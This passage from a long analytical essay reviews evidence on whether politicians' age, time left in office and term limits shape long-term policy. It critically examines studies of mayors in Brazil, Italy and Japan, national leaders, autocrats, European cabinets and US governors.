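The estimate also depends on other choices in the analysis. Dahis and colleagues give the closest elections the most weight. When they weighted all elections equally, the estimate dropped to 0.37 points, and chance alone would produce one that large about 11 percent of the time. When they fitted curves to the data instead of straight lines, it rose to 1.01 points, more than the entire average rate of loss. They also found that young mayors lowered carbon emissions per unit of local income by 11.7, compared with an average of 5.1. Taken literally,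 this would mean that the typical municipality had begun to absorb carbon, so the size of the effect is hard to believe, though the direction may be right.

They also checked forest loss four years before the young mayors were elected, when the future mayor should have made no difference. The estimated reduction was 0.40 points, with a standard error of 0.35. That is not significant, and they count the check as passed. But the estimate is not much smaller than the main result, so these municipalities may already have been clearing less forest.

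It isn't clear what the young mayors did differently, either. They didn't spend a larger share of their budgets on the environment, and they spent somewhat more on agriculture. The number of federal environmental fines barely changed. They did raise education's share of spending by three percentage points, from a base of about 20 percent, and they took on less long-term debt. Both choices favor the future and may be better evidence of a long time horizon than the forests are. But budget figures were available for fewer than half the observations. In a master's thesis covering more than 32,000 Brazilian municipal governments from 2002 to 2022, Rinderle (2023) found no coherent effect of young mayors or councilors on how towns divided their budgets.

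### Young, or from a newer generation?

Dahis, de las Heras and Saavedra have changed their explanation of why young mayors would protect forests. In *Politicians' Age and Long-Term Policy*, an October 2022 version of their paper, they attributed the result to a longer time horizon. In a February 2023 version, they attributed it instead to the mayors belonging to a new generation that had learned more about climate change at school, although they still credit the mayors' "longer time horizon" in the conclusion.

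They offer two reasons for preferring the generational explanation. One is that young mayors seem to behave alike whatever their background. Among the oldest fifth of mayors, those with a college education presided over much less deforestation than those without. College made no clear difference among young mayors, perhaps because high schools now teach what older people could learn only at university.

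This evidence is weaker than it looks. A pure age effect would also be similar for all young mayors, since a graduate and a farmer of 32 can both expect to live for decades. The effect also differed by sex. The estimated reduction was 1.62 points for young women and 0.44 for young men, a statistically significant difference. Only about one young mayor in eight was a woman, so a few places may account for the gap.

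Their other reason is that the younger of any two candidates did no better, as the last row of the table shows. An effect of 0.56 points for an 18-year gap is about 0.03 points per year of age, so an 11-year gap should produce a reduction of roughly 0.35. The estimate was instead 0.03 in the other direction, with a standard error of 0.10, which rules out a reduction that large.

But within a single election, a candidate who is 11 years younger was also born 11 years later. If each generation cared a little more about the climate than the one before, the younger candidate should again have done better. The test therefore counts against a steady effect of either age or generation. There could still be a sharp difference between candidates younger and older than about 35, but the test can't show whether it would be due to their age or their year of birth.

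Among the elections that produced the main result, the reduction in forest loss was about 0.7 points when the candidates were less than 20 years apart in age and about 0.4 points when they were further apart. This is evidence against both explanations, because if having more years left to live or belonging to a later generation led leaders to protect more forest, the reduction should have been larger when the age gap was wider.

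A better test would follow people born in the same year. A candidate born in 1969 would have counted as young at the 2004 election, at age 35, and as older at the 2016 election, at 47. If schooling explains the result, mayors born that year should have protected forests about as well at 47 as at 35.

There is some independent evidence that schooling affects views on climate. In *Impactos de prefeitos eleitos na governança ambiental*, Anastácio, Cruz and colleagues describe a study by Angrist (2024) of European reforms that made children stay at school longer. With an extra year of schooling, the share of people who believe the climate is changing rose by 1.9 percentage points, and support for measures such as renewable energy subsidies also rose. Because the law decided who got the extra year, this is good evidence that schooling caused the change. The effect is small, though, compared with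 a 74 percent cut in deforestation.

A later 2023 version of the Amazon study, by Dahis and colleagues, keeps the generational explanation and adds that young mayors hire more young officials. If so, part of the effect might come from those officials. The *Research* page of de las Heras's website lists a May 2025 version called *Young Politicians and Climate Change Mitigation*, which a journal had asked the three economists to revise. Universidad del Rosario's staff profile, *Santiago Saavedra Pineda*, lists a 2026 article called *Young Local Politicians and Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, presumably the published study. The estimate has stayed fairly stable across versions, and a 2024 version put the reduction at 0.49 points.

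Anastácio and colleagues looked for the same effect in Minas Gerais, a large state in southeastern Brazil, and didn't find it. They compared close mayoral elections between 2000 and 2020 in which one candidate was 35 or younger, and measured the clearing of native vegetation, the number of fires and the share of the budget spent on the environment. A new mayor spends the first year under a budget that the previous mayor drew up, so the researchers counted environmental spending only from the second year.

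In simple comparisons, young mayors with degrees spent more on the environment. In the close elections, neither youth nor education had a significant effect on anything the researchers measured. They conclude that the municipality's characteristics matter more than the mayor's, and that places that spend more on the environment also tend to elect young graduates. This doesn't refute the Amazon result, because mayors there have far more forest clearing to permit or prevent. But if young Brazilian politicians had all become greener by learning about climate change at school, we would expect them to be greener wherever they govern, and these results suggest they are not.

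Anastácio and colleagues also describe two studies of Chinese mayors whose results are similarly hard to reconcile. Lu and colleagues (2020) found that, among 273 cities, those with younger mayors achieved more output for a given amount of environmental damage. Zhang and colleagues (2018) counted environmental words in 80 city plans and found more of them under older mayors. Younger mayors may do more about the environment while older ones write more about it, or the cities that get young mayors may differ in other ways that explain the results.

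### Ambition in Italy

In Italy, young mayors' career ambitions seem to matter more than the extra years they have to live. Alesina and colleagues found that younger and older mayors spent and taxed about the same amount over a whole term, but younger mayors were more likely to increase spending and obtain more money from higher levels of government just before an election.

The timing of the increases distinguishes some of the explanations. A mayor who is merely more energetic should bring in extra money every year, and one who cares more about the distant future should invest throughout the term. Of the three, only an ambitious mayor has a reason to wait until the year before a vote. The strategy also seems to work, since towns with larger pre-election increases re-elected their mayors more often, and younger mayors were more likely to win again.

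Because the ages in each contest differ, Alesina and colleagues converted the gap between towns into an effect for each year of the mayor's age:

effect of one year of age = (outcome under older winners − outcome under younger winners) / (average age of older winners − average age of younger winners)

Alesina and colleagues compared older and younger winners at the point where the election is a tie. Across all the elections, the older winners averaged 52 years old and the younger ones 43.5, so the two groups were much closer in age than the candidates in the main Amazon comparison. Older winners also had about a year more political experience and half a year less education. The researchers adjusted for these differences, then estimated how much unrecorded differences could change the results. Their conclusions hold if unrecorded differences matter no more than the recorded ones. They state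 this assumption explicitly, but nobody can check it.

The increase in spending includes investment, so a young mayor's pre-election project may still be a school that lasts fifty years. Ambition affects when a town builds and may favor projects that can open before election day, but it does not necessarily reduce how much the town builds. Young Italian politicians may even be more willing to do some unpopular things. Alesina and colleagues mention a study by Casaburi and Troiano in which younger politicians enforced taxes more after a campaign against tax evasion.

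### Nurseries and nursing homes in Japan

Japanese mayors have unusual freedom to act, but few of them are young. Nearly all run as independents, they alone draft the budget, and they can serve as many four-year terms as voters allow. *Does the Underrepresentation of Young People in Political Institutions Matter* (McClean 2021) covers 12,191 candidates in 6,371 mayoral elections between 2006 and 2019. The median winner was 62. Only 113 winners were under 40, and three were under 30.

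McClean counted mayors under 50 as young and studied close elections between them and older candidates. From the year before the election to the second year of the term, spending on child welfare grew by about 36 percent more under the young winners than under the older ones. In the average municipality, this came to nearly 21,000 yen, or $192, for each child under 15. Spending on the elderly did not change, so the young mayors had not paid for the increase by cutting services for pensioners.

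They also changed how they spent it. Spending on subsidies, which help parents immediately, fell. Investment rose, mostly in buildings such as nurseries and daycare centers. McClean describes the increase as a doubling, but its size is very uncertain, with a margin of error from about 7 percent to nearly sevenfold.

Naomi Koshi, who was mayor of Otsu at 37, built 20 nurseries with room for 2,000 children and ended the city's long waiting lists. The nurseries were an investment, but many of the parents on those lists were voters who wanted a place soon. A mayor doesn't need much patience to build a nursery that opens within a term. A politician in their thirties would also think of nurseries because they have small children or friends who do. McClean accepts that young mayors may favor young families because they share their preferences, understand their problems or expect their votes, none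 of which has to do with time horizons.

McClean's comparison of mayors aged 70 and over with younger ones is more useful here. It found no difference in total spending on the elderly, but the older mayors moved money from long-term investment, such as care facilities, to immediate benefits. Both kinds of spending help the elderly, so loyalty to one's own age group can't easily explain the change. Older mayors may instead see little point in facilities that won't open for several years.

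This is the best evidence in these studies that a leader's remaining years affect long-term policy. It does not show whether the years left in office or the years left to live matter. A 74-year-old mayor has less of both than a younger one, and Japan has no term limit that would separate them. The mayor may also prefer immediate payments because friends of the same age need them.

Selection could also bias the result. McClean notes that most research finds voters more prejudiced against old candidates than young ones. If so, Marshall's argument about close elections applies in reverse, and a 70-year-old who ties with a younger rival probably has some compensating strength, such as competence. The shift toward short-term benefits happened despite any such strength, unless the strength was a talent for handing out benefits.

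The Japanese and Italian findings need not conflict. An ambitious 40-year-old mayor in Japan can hope to hold the same office for twenty years and take credit for whatever gets built, while one in Italy usually has at most two terms and must make an impression quickly. The same ambition could therefore encourage investment in Japan and pre-election spending in Italy. No study has tested this, but it would explain why youth alone poorly predicts what a mayor will do.

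### How much the remaining years can explain

McClean's expectation that young politicians would be more patient comes from research on the general public. This research compares how people of different ages save and invest, using tax and financial records, and how they choose between gambles in experiments. Several of the studies suggest that young people are more willing to take a risk or give something up now for a larger payoff later. Economists have also built models in which young voters accept the upheaval of a reform more readily because they will enjoy its results for longer.

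Much of this evidence does not separate patience from attitudes to risk. A retired teacher who sells her shares may be patient but have too few years left to recover from a crash. Someone who turns down a gamble may dislike uncertainty but not mind waiting.

Even if patience does not change with age, an older person will be alive for fewer of the benefits. How much this matters depends on when the benefits arrive. Suppose a young mayor has 48 years to live and an older rival has 30, a difference about equal to the age gap in the Amazon study. Both apply the discount factor of 0.97 used earlier and count only benefits that arrive in their lifetimes. A benefit that starts now and continues every year is worth about 28 percent more to the young mayor than to the rival. If it starts in twenty years, it is worth 2.2 times as much to the young mayor as to the rival.

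Lifespan could in principle matter a good deal for slow problems such as climate change. But the forest in one municipality has almost no effect on the climate its mayor will live in, and even 2.2 times that effect would be negligible. A young mayor who protects the forest for the climate's sake must therefore care about other people or about a principle.

Nurseries, roads and care homes start to bring benefits within a few years, so remaining lifespan should hardly affect whether a mayor of 35 or 55 supports them. Both will almost certainly live to see them open. Lifespan could begin to matter at 75, when death or illness within a term is a real possibility. McClean found that old mayors favored the short term at roughly this age.

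The evidence supports ambition more than lifespan or generation as an explanation for what young mayors do, because in Italy their spending rises at times that only elections explain. A generational difference is a plausible explanation for the Amazon results, but the tests by Dahis and colleagues do not favor it over a simple effect of being under 35. The years a leader has left to live may matter at the very end of a career, but there is little sign that they matter between early adulthood and the late sixties.

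Having children may give leaders a legacy motive. The Amazon data allow a rough check, since married mayors are more likely to be parents. Marriage made no measurable difference to deforestation among young mayors. Among the oldest fifth, married mayors presided over more deforestation than unmarried ones. But marriage is a poor proxy for number of children, and it may go along with owning land or having conservative views.

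### Presidents and prime ministers

The evidence is much thinner at the national level. One group of researchers compiled data on the ages, careers and families of 154 presidents and prime ministers who governed 27 OECD countries, mostly rich democracies, between 1992 and 2017. They compared each country's carbon emissions and renewable energy capacity, both per person, under different leaders, adjusting for income, population and changes that affected every country at once.

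Older leaders were associated with lower emissions and more renewable capacity, the opposite of what a simple lifespan argument predicts. Parents did no better or worse than leaders without children. But 92 percent of the leaders were parents, and the dozen or so who were not are far too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

The researchers were most interested in the 19 leaders who had worked in business. While one of them was in power, emissions were about 5 percent higher and renewable capacity was 28 percent lower. The emissions finding held up when the researchers compared countries before and after such a leader took over with countries that never had one. Emissions had been falling, but the decline stalled after the leader took over. The renewables finding did not hold up, because capacity had already been slipping before the business leaders arrived.

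None of this shows that a leader's age or career caused the change. The researchers point out that a country's turn to the right might lead it both to elect a businessman and to weaken its climate rules. Nobody has used close elections to address this problem here, and a sample of 154 leaders would include few of them.

Leaders age steadily in office, so the effect of age is hard to separate from other trends over the same years. If a chancellor governs from 51 to 63 and her country's emissions fall faster than other countries' throughout that time, perhaps because old coal plants are closing, the fall will look like an effect of her age. Emissions also respond slowly to policy, because a prime minister in the second year of a term inherits power stations that earlier leaders approved.

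Adjusting for political experience also changes what the comparison means. Among leaders with the same number of years in politics, the older ones entered at a later age. For example, a 52-year-old with 30 years' experience started at about 22, while a 62-year-old with the same experience started at about 32. The study may therefore have found that leaders who entered politics later do better on climate, which has little to do with how long they expect to live. When the researchers left out the other traits, age was still associated with lower emissions, but its link with renewable energy disappeared. Experience, which had previously been associated with higher emissions, was now associated with lower ones.

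There is good reason to doubt that the behavior of young mayors predicts that of young presidents, because the ages barely overlap. Dahis and colleagues found their effect among mayors of about 35 and under, while the average national leader in the OECD study was 55. The Amazon comparison of any two candidates is more relevant to a choice between a prime minister of 45 and one of 60, and in that comparison electing the younger candidate made no difference. McClean's cutoffs of 50 and 70 are closer to the choices that national electorates face.

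A Japanese mayor who wants nurseries can put them in the budget, but a prime minister has far less freedom. Jones and Olken found no effect on growth when democratic leaders died. A leader's age might still matter nationally for decisions the leader controls personally, such as which subjects to raise at a summit, but it should matter less for budgets, where many other people have a say. McClean describes a similar pattern in the US Congress, where Curry and Haydon (2018) found that older members sponsored more bills on issues important to the elderly, but only when those issues attracted little attention. On prominent bills, the age of the voters in a member's district mattered instead.

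Career ambition probably changes most between local office and the highest national office. Naomichi Suzuki became mayor of Yubari, a bankrupt mining town, in his early thirties. He abolished the post of vice mayor and persuaded the central government to reschedule the town's debts, which freed money for infants' medical care. In 2019 he became the youngest governor in Japan. A president or prime minister has no higher national office to aim for and can only try to keep the one they have. Their ambition therefore depends more on how long they expect to remain in power than on their age.

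## Whether leaders who expect to stay in office invest more

Researchers can't directly observe how long a leader expects to stay in power, so they have to estimate it. They usually identify the circumstances that have ended other governments, then use these to calculate each government's risk of losing power in a given year. Most studies that do this find that governments borrow more when they seem likely to lose power soon. It is much less clear that secure governments invest more, and several studies find that leaders who have served for a long time govern worse.

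### Estimating a leader's prospects

Yan and Lin (2020), in *How time horizons of autocrats impact health expenditure*, estimated the prospects of authoritarian regimes in 95 countries between 1995 and 2010. They began with a statistical model that relates how long regimes lasted to income per person, ethnic and religious divisions, armed conflict and the type of dictatorship. The model then gave every regime an expected lifetime, T, for each year, based on its circumstances at the time. They assumed that a regime's risk of falling doesn't change merely because it has grown older, which gives

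chance of surviving t more years = e^(−t/T)

An expected lifetime of 19.5 years corresponds to a 95 percent chance of surviving each year, and a lifetime of 3.5 years to a 75 percent chance. The earlier example of two leaders deciding whether to build disease laboratories used these same chances.

The method assumes that rulers' own estimates of their prospects roughly match the model's. A dictator may know of a plot that no dataset records, or may feel safe the week before a coup. The model's estimate is also for the regime rather than its leader. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party governed for about seventy years, but from the 1930s each of its presidents served a single six-year term, so a president in his fifth year had a short time horizon in office even if the party expected to stay in power much longer.

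In democracies, researchers can use election results to estimate how likely a government is to stay in power. In *Fiscal Deficits and Executive Planning Horizons*, Seiferling compares the governing party's lead in seats with past swings between the two largest parties. If a government leads by ten percentage points, and the incumbent lost more than ten points against its rival in about a fifth of past elections, its estimated chance of losing the lead is about 20 percent. Most countries have held too few elections for a simple count, so he smooths the record of past swings into a continuous curve.

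This measure has two versions, one built from results in individual districts and the other from national totals. They should agree closely, but their correlation is only 0.28, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The national version also treats single-party states as having no risk of a change in power, although a coup can remove their rulers.

Even with better measures, good governance may be what makes leaders secure, rather than the reverse. Deficits can mislead in a similar way. If a government that fears defeat borrows to pay for something popular and wins comfortably as a result, the data will show borrowing by a government that seems to have been secure.

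Using past election swings removes part of the problem of reverse causation, since this year's budget can't have affected an election in the 1990s. But the governing party's current lead in seats partly reflects how well it governed before the last election.

### Dictators with time to invest

Foreign aid is a useful test because it gives a ruler money to invest or consume. Wright used data on dictatorships in 71 developing countries from 1961 to 2001. More aid was associated with economic growth under dictators with long time horizons, and with a shrinking economy under those with short ones. He argues that a ruler who expects to lose power spends the money on repression and on buying off opponents, or keeps it as personal insurance.

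That fits Olson's argument about rulers who expect to stay. However, aid may also work better under secure dictators for other reasons. For example, a new road does more for the economy when nobody is fighting over the territory it crosses. The outcome measured is also growth, so the finding doesn't directly show that secure dictators invested the aid.

Yan and Lin found that when a regime's expected lifetime doubles, health spending rises by about 0.8 percent of GDP. In a country that spends 5 percent of GDP on health, this is an increase of nearly a sixth. The increase was somewhat larger when they used a stricter definition of dictatorship.

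The study's measure of health spending, however, includes what patients pay privately, which a ruler's expectations would not obviously explain. Its measure of time horizons is also a problem. The study compares each country with itself over time, and ethnic and religious divisions barely change in fifteen years, so most of the change in a regime's expected lifetime must come from income, armed conflict and changes in the type of regime. All three can affect health spending directly, as when a civil war closes clinics.

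They also examined three countries in more detail, comparing each with a weighted average of other countries that had closely matched its earlier health spending. Chad spent 5.7 percent of GDP on health in 2004, when a civil war was beginning, and 3.9 percent in 2005. The comparison average rose from 5.9 to 6.7 percent. But Chad had started to export oil in 2003, and an oil boom raises GDP, which lowers health spending as a share of GDP even if no health budget is cut.

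Rwanda's health spending, by contrast, rose from 4.2 to 6.3 percent of GDP the year after it signed a peace deal with the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2002, while the comparison group's reached only 5.0 percent. Coincidence is less likely when spending falls with war in one country and rises with peace in another, but the two cases still don't separate the effect of the ruler's expectations from war's other effects on the budget.

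### Governments that expect to lose

Parliamentary governments are easier to study because they rarely know exactly when the next election will be. A coalition may collapse, or a prime minister may call an early vote. *Cabinet Durability and Fiscal Discipline* (Fortunato and Loftis 2018) used this uncertainty to study spending in 15 European democracies. It predicted how long each cabinet would last from facts such as whether it had a majority, how many parties sat in parliament and how much time remained before the law required an election. The predicted duration of a minority cabinet was 28 percent shorter than that of an otherwise similar majority cabinet.

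Fortunato and Loftis tested the method 500 times, each time fitting the model to nine tenths of the cabinets and predicting how long the remaining tenth would last. Most predictions were within a year of the actual duration, although the model tended to overestimate the duration of cabinets that collapsed quickly.

Deficits rose by about a quarter of a percentage point of GDP for each year cut from a cabinet's expected remaining life. Cabinets that had already outlived their predicted end ran deficits 0.57 points higher than the rest. Predicted time left also explained total spending better than actual time left did, as it should if governments act on their expectations, because a cabinet can't plan around a collapse it doesn't foresee.

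Fortunato and Loftis conclude that governments were spending because an election was near. To check whether short-lived cabinets instead spend heavily because they have to rush their programs through, they added each cabinet's total predicted life to the analysis. A cabinet with one year left spent about the same whether it had originally expected to last two years or four.

The test is evidence against the explanation that cabinets rush to carry out a program. It doesn't rule out the effect of a short office horizon, because a cabinet nearing an election is also nearing its possible departure. But two details favor the electoral explanation. The measure is the time left until the next election, and it excludes the risk that another cabinet will take over without one. Social transfers, which pay money directly to households, also rose as the election approached.

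Institutions can offset this pressure. *International oversight of fiscal discipline* (Franchino 2023) extended the analysis to all members of the European Union between 1994 and 2019. Under the EU's excessive deficit procedure, the member states' finance ministers examine a government that borrows too much and tell it to cut back. Governments under this scrutiny while drafting a budget reduced their deficits by about 0.56 percent of GDP, even though the ministers had never imposed a fine. That reduction was enough to cancel the effect of expecting two fewer years in office.

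The widest study of this kind, Seiferling's analysis of 79 countries, has two quite different results. He first assumed that deficits rise steadily with the chance of losing power. Under that assumption, a government certain to lose ran a deficit 0.86 percent of GDP higher than one certain to stay, or 0.75 percent higher when he compared whole coalitions instead of the largest parties. He then allowed the relationship to be curved. The table shows what each version predicts when he compares the largest parties.

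| Chance of losing power | Extra deficit if the effect is steady (% of GDP) | Extra deficit if the effect can bend (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| 75% | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 100% | 0.86 | −0.13 |

In the last column, governments borrow most when the election result is in doubt, and those certain to lose borrow slightly less than those certain to stay. This is what we would expect if politicians borrowed to win votes, because borrowing can't help a government that is sure to lose. If they borrowed because they would not be around to repay the debt, governments certain to lose should borrow most.

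The data don't show which version is right. The bend was statistically significant when he compared the largest parties but not when he compared coalitions. Few governments in the sample faced a high chance of losing, so both predictions for a government certain to lose extrapolate well beyond most of the data. In a smaller sample of 21 countries with district-level results, the chance of losing had no clear effect in either version.

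A government may also borrow because it is thinking about what happens after it leaves office. Economists have suggested that a conservative government expecting a left-wing successor might run up debt to leave it less to spend. Seiferling found some support for this. Compared with a centrist government, a right-wing one ran a budget balance about 0.7 percent of GDP better when its main opponent was also on the right, but almost no better when its opponent was on the left.

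Deficits are a poor measure of long-term investment, because a government can borrow to build laboratories that last forty years or balance its budget by closing them. The European evidence shows that cabinets shift costs into the future when they expect an election, but it doesn't show that secure cabinets spend the money they save on anything with long-term benefits.

Expecting to stay in office can even make governments less willing to accept some long-term commitments. Daniel Blake found in 2013 that governments with longer horizons kept more policy freedom when they signed investment treaties. A prime minister who expects to leave next year can accept strict rules because they will mostly restrict a successor, while one who expects to govern for a decade will have to follow them. Leaders who expect to stay may therefore be more reluctant to act on problems that require governments to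 limit their own freedom.

### Leaders who have already served for years

Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita argue in *Political Life Cycles* that public services get worse as a leader settles into power, the opposite of what might be expected if security encourages investment. In their account, leaders need the support of people such as generals or party bosses. A new leader has to accept help from whoever offers it and only gradually learns which supporters to trust. The leader drops the others as they are identified.

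Suppose the leader trusts a share a of the initial supporters, and each year has a chance q of recognizing any particular supporter who ought to go. After t years, a supporter's chance of losing their place that year is

r = q(1 − a)(1 − q)^t / (a + (1 − a)(1 − q)^t)

If a is 0.5 and q is 0.3, a supporter has a 15 percent chance of losing their place in the leader's first year. That chance falls to about 4 percent after five years and to less than 1 percent after ten.

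The surviving supporters can then count on many more years of rewards if the leader stays, so they become more loyal and more willing to put down a revolt. The leader can give them less and still be safer than before. Public goods decline most, because new leaders provide them partly to prevent rebellion, which loyal supporters make less likely.

In this model, leaders provide fewer public goods as they become more secure. But the model assumes that leaders try to do as well as possible in each period separately, without planning for later ones, so it leaves out Olson's reason for expecting secure rulers to invest. Whether planning ahead would make up for the reduction in public goods remains open.

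Melnick and colleagues tested the argument with data from 165 countries between 1970 and 2019. Between a leader's first and tenth year in office, public goods fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation and freedom of assembly by about a fifth, while torture increased. The differences between political systems were much larger. Public goods rose by about two fifths of a standard deviation with a move from a system in which leaders depend on relatively few supporters to one in which they depend on many.

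The measure of public goods is an expert rating of whether people get equal access to public services regardless of their political group, so a country could score well by giving everyone equally little. Melnick and colleagues also looked at spending on health, education and defense as an alternative measure. This spending tended to fall with time in office too, but the results were not statistically significant.

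It is also uncertain whether individual leaders get worse the longer they stay, because those who last fifteen years may have been unusually ruthless from the beginning. To check this, Melnick and colleagues compared each leader only with the same leader in other years. The results for freedom of assembly and torture persisted, but the decline in public goods was no longer significant. Since leaders served for only about four years on average, this test may have been too weak to detect a small decline. Still, the evidence that long-serving leaders become more repressive is stronger than the evidence that they stop investing.

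Long rule by a party seems to go with looser budgets too. In *The Fiscal Effects of Political Tenure*, Cintolesi, Iorio and Mattozzi added up the years each ruling party or coalition had held power since its country became a democracy. Between 1972 and 2014, a 10 percent increase in a party's time in power raised the deficit by 0.21 percent of GDP. If each further 10 percent increase has the same effect, doubling that time would raise the deficit by about 1.5 percent of GDP, more than any estimate for governments that expect to lose.

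Years already served are different from years still to come, which may explain why these findings seem to contradict the European ones. A president in the ninth year of a ten-year limit has served for a long time but has a short office horizon, while a newly elected president may have all ten years ahead. In a dictatorship, past and remaining years may rise together, because a ruler who has removed every rival has already served for a long time and, health permitting, will stay for a long time. Studies that count only past years don't distinguish between these cases.

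### Replacing the incumbent

The distinction also changes how to read the best evidence that new leaders do better. *Electoral Turnovers* (Marx, Pons and Rollet, 2022) covers national elections held around the world between 1946 and 2018, and identifies an incumbent candidate or party in 2,489 of them. It compares countries where the incumbent narrowly lost with countries where the incumbent narrowly won.

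Marx and colleagues found that defeating the incumbent improved a country's performance over the next four years by 0.28 standard deviations, on an index that combines the economy, human development and the quality of democracy. The benefit grew gradually until about the third year. They estimated a somewhat larger effect, 0.34 standard deviations, for actually replacing the head of the government or state. The winning challengers were not especially young, so their remaining lifespan probably does not explain the improvement.

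Marshall's warning about close elections also applies here. An incumbent who barely survives may be worse than most incumbents, and a weak incumbent may attract a strong challenger. Marx and colleagues addressed this by looking at elections held after changes in world oil prices had hurt the country, when voters may have punished the government for bad luck. In those elections, the benefit of replacing the incumbent was between 0.13 and 0.16, about half as large as in the full sample.

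Marx and colleagues found no sign that the benefit of a change of power is largest after a long period of rule, the pattern to expect if power simply corrupts leaders over time. If anything, the benefit was larger when the previous change had been recent, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

The two winners also differ in how long they can expect to stay in office. A narrowly re-elected incumbent has good reason to expect defeat next time and is more likely to be approaching a term limit, while a successful challenger is often new to the office. The challenger may therefore expect to stay longer, so the result may partly support the idea that leaders govern better when they expect a long time in office. Marx and colleagues suggest that narrowly re-elected leaders do have weaker incentives, although they think term limits alone are unlikely to explain their result.

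Inflation and trade account for the largest economic gains. Both can improve within a single term, so a country could score higher on this index while neglecting pensions or flood defenses.

### What security takes away

A longer office horizon gives leaders more reason to care about the future, but the security that produces it may leave them with less reason to care what anyone thinks. A leader who provides good services in order to stay in power gains roughly

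d × (increase in the chance of staying) × (value of being in office)

where d is the discount factor. Security raises the last term, because a safe leader has more years to lose. It usually lowers the middle one, because a leader without serious rivals will survive whether or not the clinics work.

Suppose being in office is worth 10 a year and the discount factor is 0.97, as before. Office is then worth about 37 to an insecure leader, who has a 75 percent chance of staying each year, and about 127 to a secure leader, who has a 95 percent chance. If providing good services raises the insecure leader's chance of surviving this year by ten percentage points, it is worth about 3.6 to that leader. It is worth the same to the secure leader if it raises their chance by about three points. If it raises the secure leader's chance by only one point, it is worth about 1.2 to them, and the insecure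 leader has more reason to provide good services.

This could reconcile much of the conflicting evidence. Secure leaders should do well where their survival still depends partly on performance, and badly where it doesn't. Consistent with this, Marx and colleagues found that replacing incumbents helped more in countries with weaker checks on the executive, although the difference was not statistically significant.

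However, accountability helps only with things people can notice. Voters can see whether a clinic is open, but they may never learn whether a laboratory is ready for an epidemic that hasn't happened. An insecure leader gains few votes by building the laboratory, so a secure leader's freedom from voters does less harm here. The evidence that security worsens everyday government may therefore overstate the harm to the least visible long-term policies. Because voters rarely notice when these policies are neglected, a secure leader who neglects them is also unlikely to be punished before an epidemic comes.

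### AIDS drugs and the capacity to deliver

Even a patient leader needs a government that can carry out a plan. In *The Politics of Anti-Retroviral Drugs in Africa*, Little (2010) studied why some African countries provided far more AIDS treatment than others. The drugs don't cure the disease, but they can keep people alive for many years. Even after their price had fallen from more than $12,000 per patient per year to between $120 and $500, Botswana was treating over 75 percent of the patients who needed them, while Somalia was treating less than 1 percent.

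Little compared 40 countries in 2006, using an index of state capacity based on World Bank ratings of factors such as the rule of law and government effectiveness. Countries one point higher on the index, which runs from roughly −2.5 to 2.5, tended to treat about 15 percent more of the patients in need. The difference was about 12 percentage points after he adjusted for HIV prevalence, health spending, foreign funding and ethnic divisions. Neither the level of democracy nor the number of past changes of power made a clear difference.

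These results favor institutions over leaders' horizons, but less decisively than they appear to. Little's study counted past changes of power rather than estimating how long the current president expected to stay. His capacity index also includes a rating of political stability, which reflects how likely a government seems to be overthrown, so a country could score well partly because its leader was secure. When he entered the index's ratings separately, none had a clear effect of its own, since countries that do well on one tend to do well on the others.

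Treatment is also a weak test of leaders' patience, because patients benefit soon after they start taking the drugs and foreign donors paid for much of the effort. Preventing infections would be a better test, since many of the deaths it avoids would otherwise have come years later.

Security in office did not by itself determine how Botswana and South Africa responded to AIDS. The same party had governed Botswana since independence in 1966, and in January 2002 the country opened Africa's first public clinic to provide AIDS drugs. South Africa's governing party was also secure, with about two thirds of the seats in parliament. But its president, Thabo Mbeki, doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and his government resisted providing the drugs. As Little describes, activists used South Africa's democratic institutions to change the policy against the government's wishes. Mbeki's beliefs explain his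 resistance better than how long he expected to stay in office.

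## How elections and term limits change long-term policy

Term limits shorten the time a leader can expect to stay in office, but they also remove the need to please voters, so they could either reduce or increase long-term investment. Research on environmental policy in American states has found both effects, depending on what voters wanted.

### Courting a minority

In *How Elections Matter*, List and Sturm (2006) model elections for governor in which most voters care only about how much the state spends, and choose between a left-wing and a right-wing candidate on that basis. Two small groups vote only on environmental policy, a "green" group that wants more of it and a "brown" group that wants less. Governors can serve two terms, and voters cannot observe their private views on the environment.

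Suppose green voters outnumber brown ones, and a governor in her first term privately opposes a new environmental program. Adopting it wins her the green votes and loses her the brown ones. She adopts it if

gain in the chance of re-election × discount factor × value of another term > cost of acting against her own views

Suppose the program raises a governor's chance of re-election by eight percentage points, the discount factor for a whole term is 0.9, and another term is worth 10 to her. Her expected gain from adopting the program is then 0.08 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.72. If the cost is 0.5, she adopts it. In her second term she cannot run again, so the gain is zero and she drops the program. List and Sturm also let the cost vary, so governors sometimes refuse to adopt the program even when it would help them win re-election. In this example, she would refuse if the cost were above 9, even if the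 program guaranteed her a second term.

The gain depends on how close the election is likely to be. Suppose green voters outnumber brown ones by 4 percent of the electorate. In a tight race, each extra point of the vote might raise the governor's chance of winning by two points, giving the gain of eight points. If she is far ahead, each extra point might raise her chance by only half a point. The left side is then 0.18, and she follows her own views from the start.

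Green voters know that some governors are pretending, so in the model pandering works only while it is fairly uncommon. Suppose half of all politicians are privately green, and the other half adopt the program in their first term 30 percent of the time. Then 65 percent of first-term governors adopt it, and 77 percent of those adopters are sincere and will keep it. A newcomer would adopt it only 65 percent of the time, so green voters do better to re-elect the governor. But if insincere governors adopted it 60 percent of the time, only 63 percent of adopters would be sincere, while a newcomer would adopt it 80 percent of the time, so green voters would have no reason to reward the program.

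### What American governors did

List and Sturm tested the model on 48 states between 1970 and 2000. They added up each state's spending on fish and game, forests and parks, and other natural resources, which came to about $27 per person a year in early-1980s prices, or 1.8 percent of state spending. They classified eight states as green based on the share of residents who belonged to three big environmental organizations. Even in Vermont, which had the largest share, only about 2 percent of residents were members.

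They then compared years when a state's governor could run again with years when the governor could not, adjusting for national changes and each state's own trend. The table shows how spending per person differed when the governor was term-limited.

| States | Difference under a term-limited governor | Share of average spending |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 | +$0.79 | +3% |
| 40 brown states | +$1.12 | +4% |
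| 8 green states | −$1.71 | −6% |
| Brown states, if the governor's last race was a near tie | +$2.48 | +9% |
| Green states, if the governor's last race was a near tie | −$5.43 | −20% |

The gap between green and brown states was $2.83, with a standard error of $1.10. It was larger after close races, as the model predicts, and disappeared for governors who had won about 70 percent of the vote in brown states or 65 percent in green ones.

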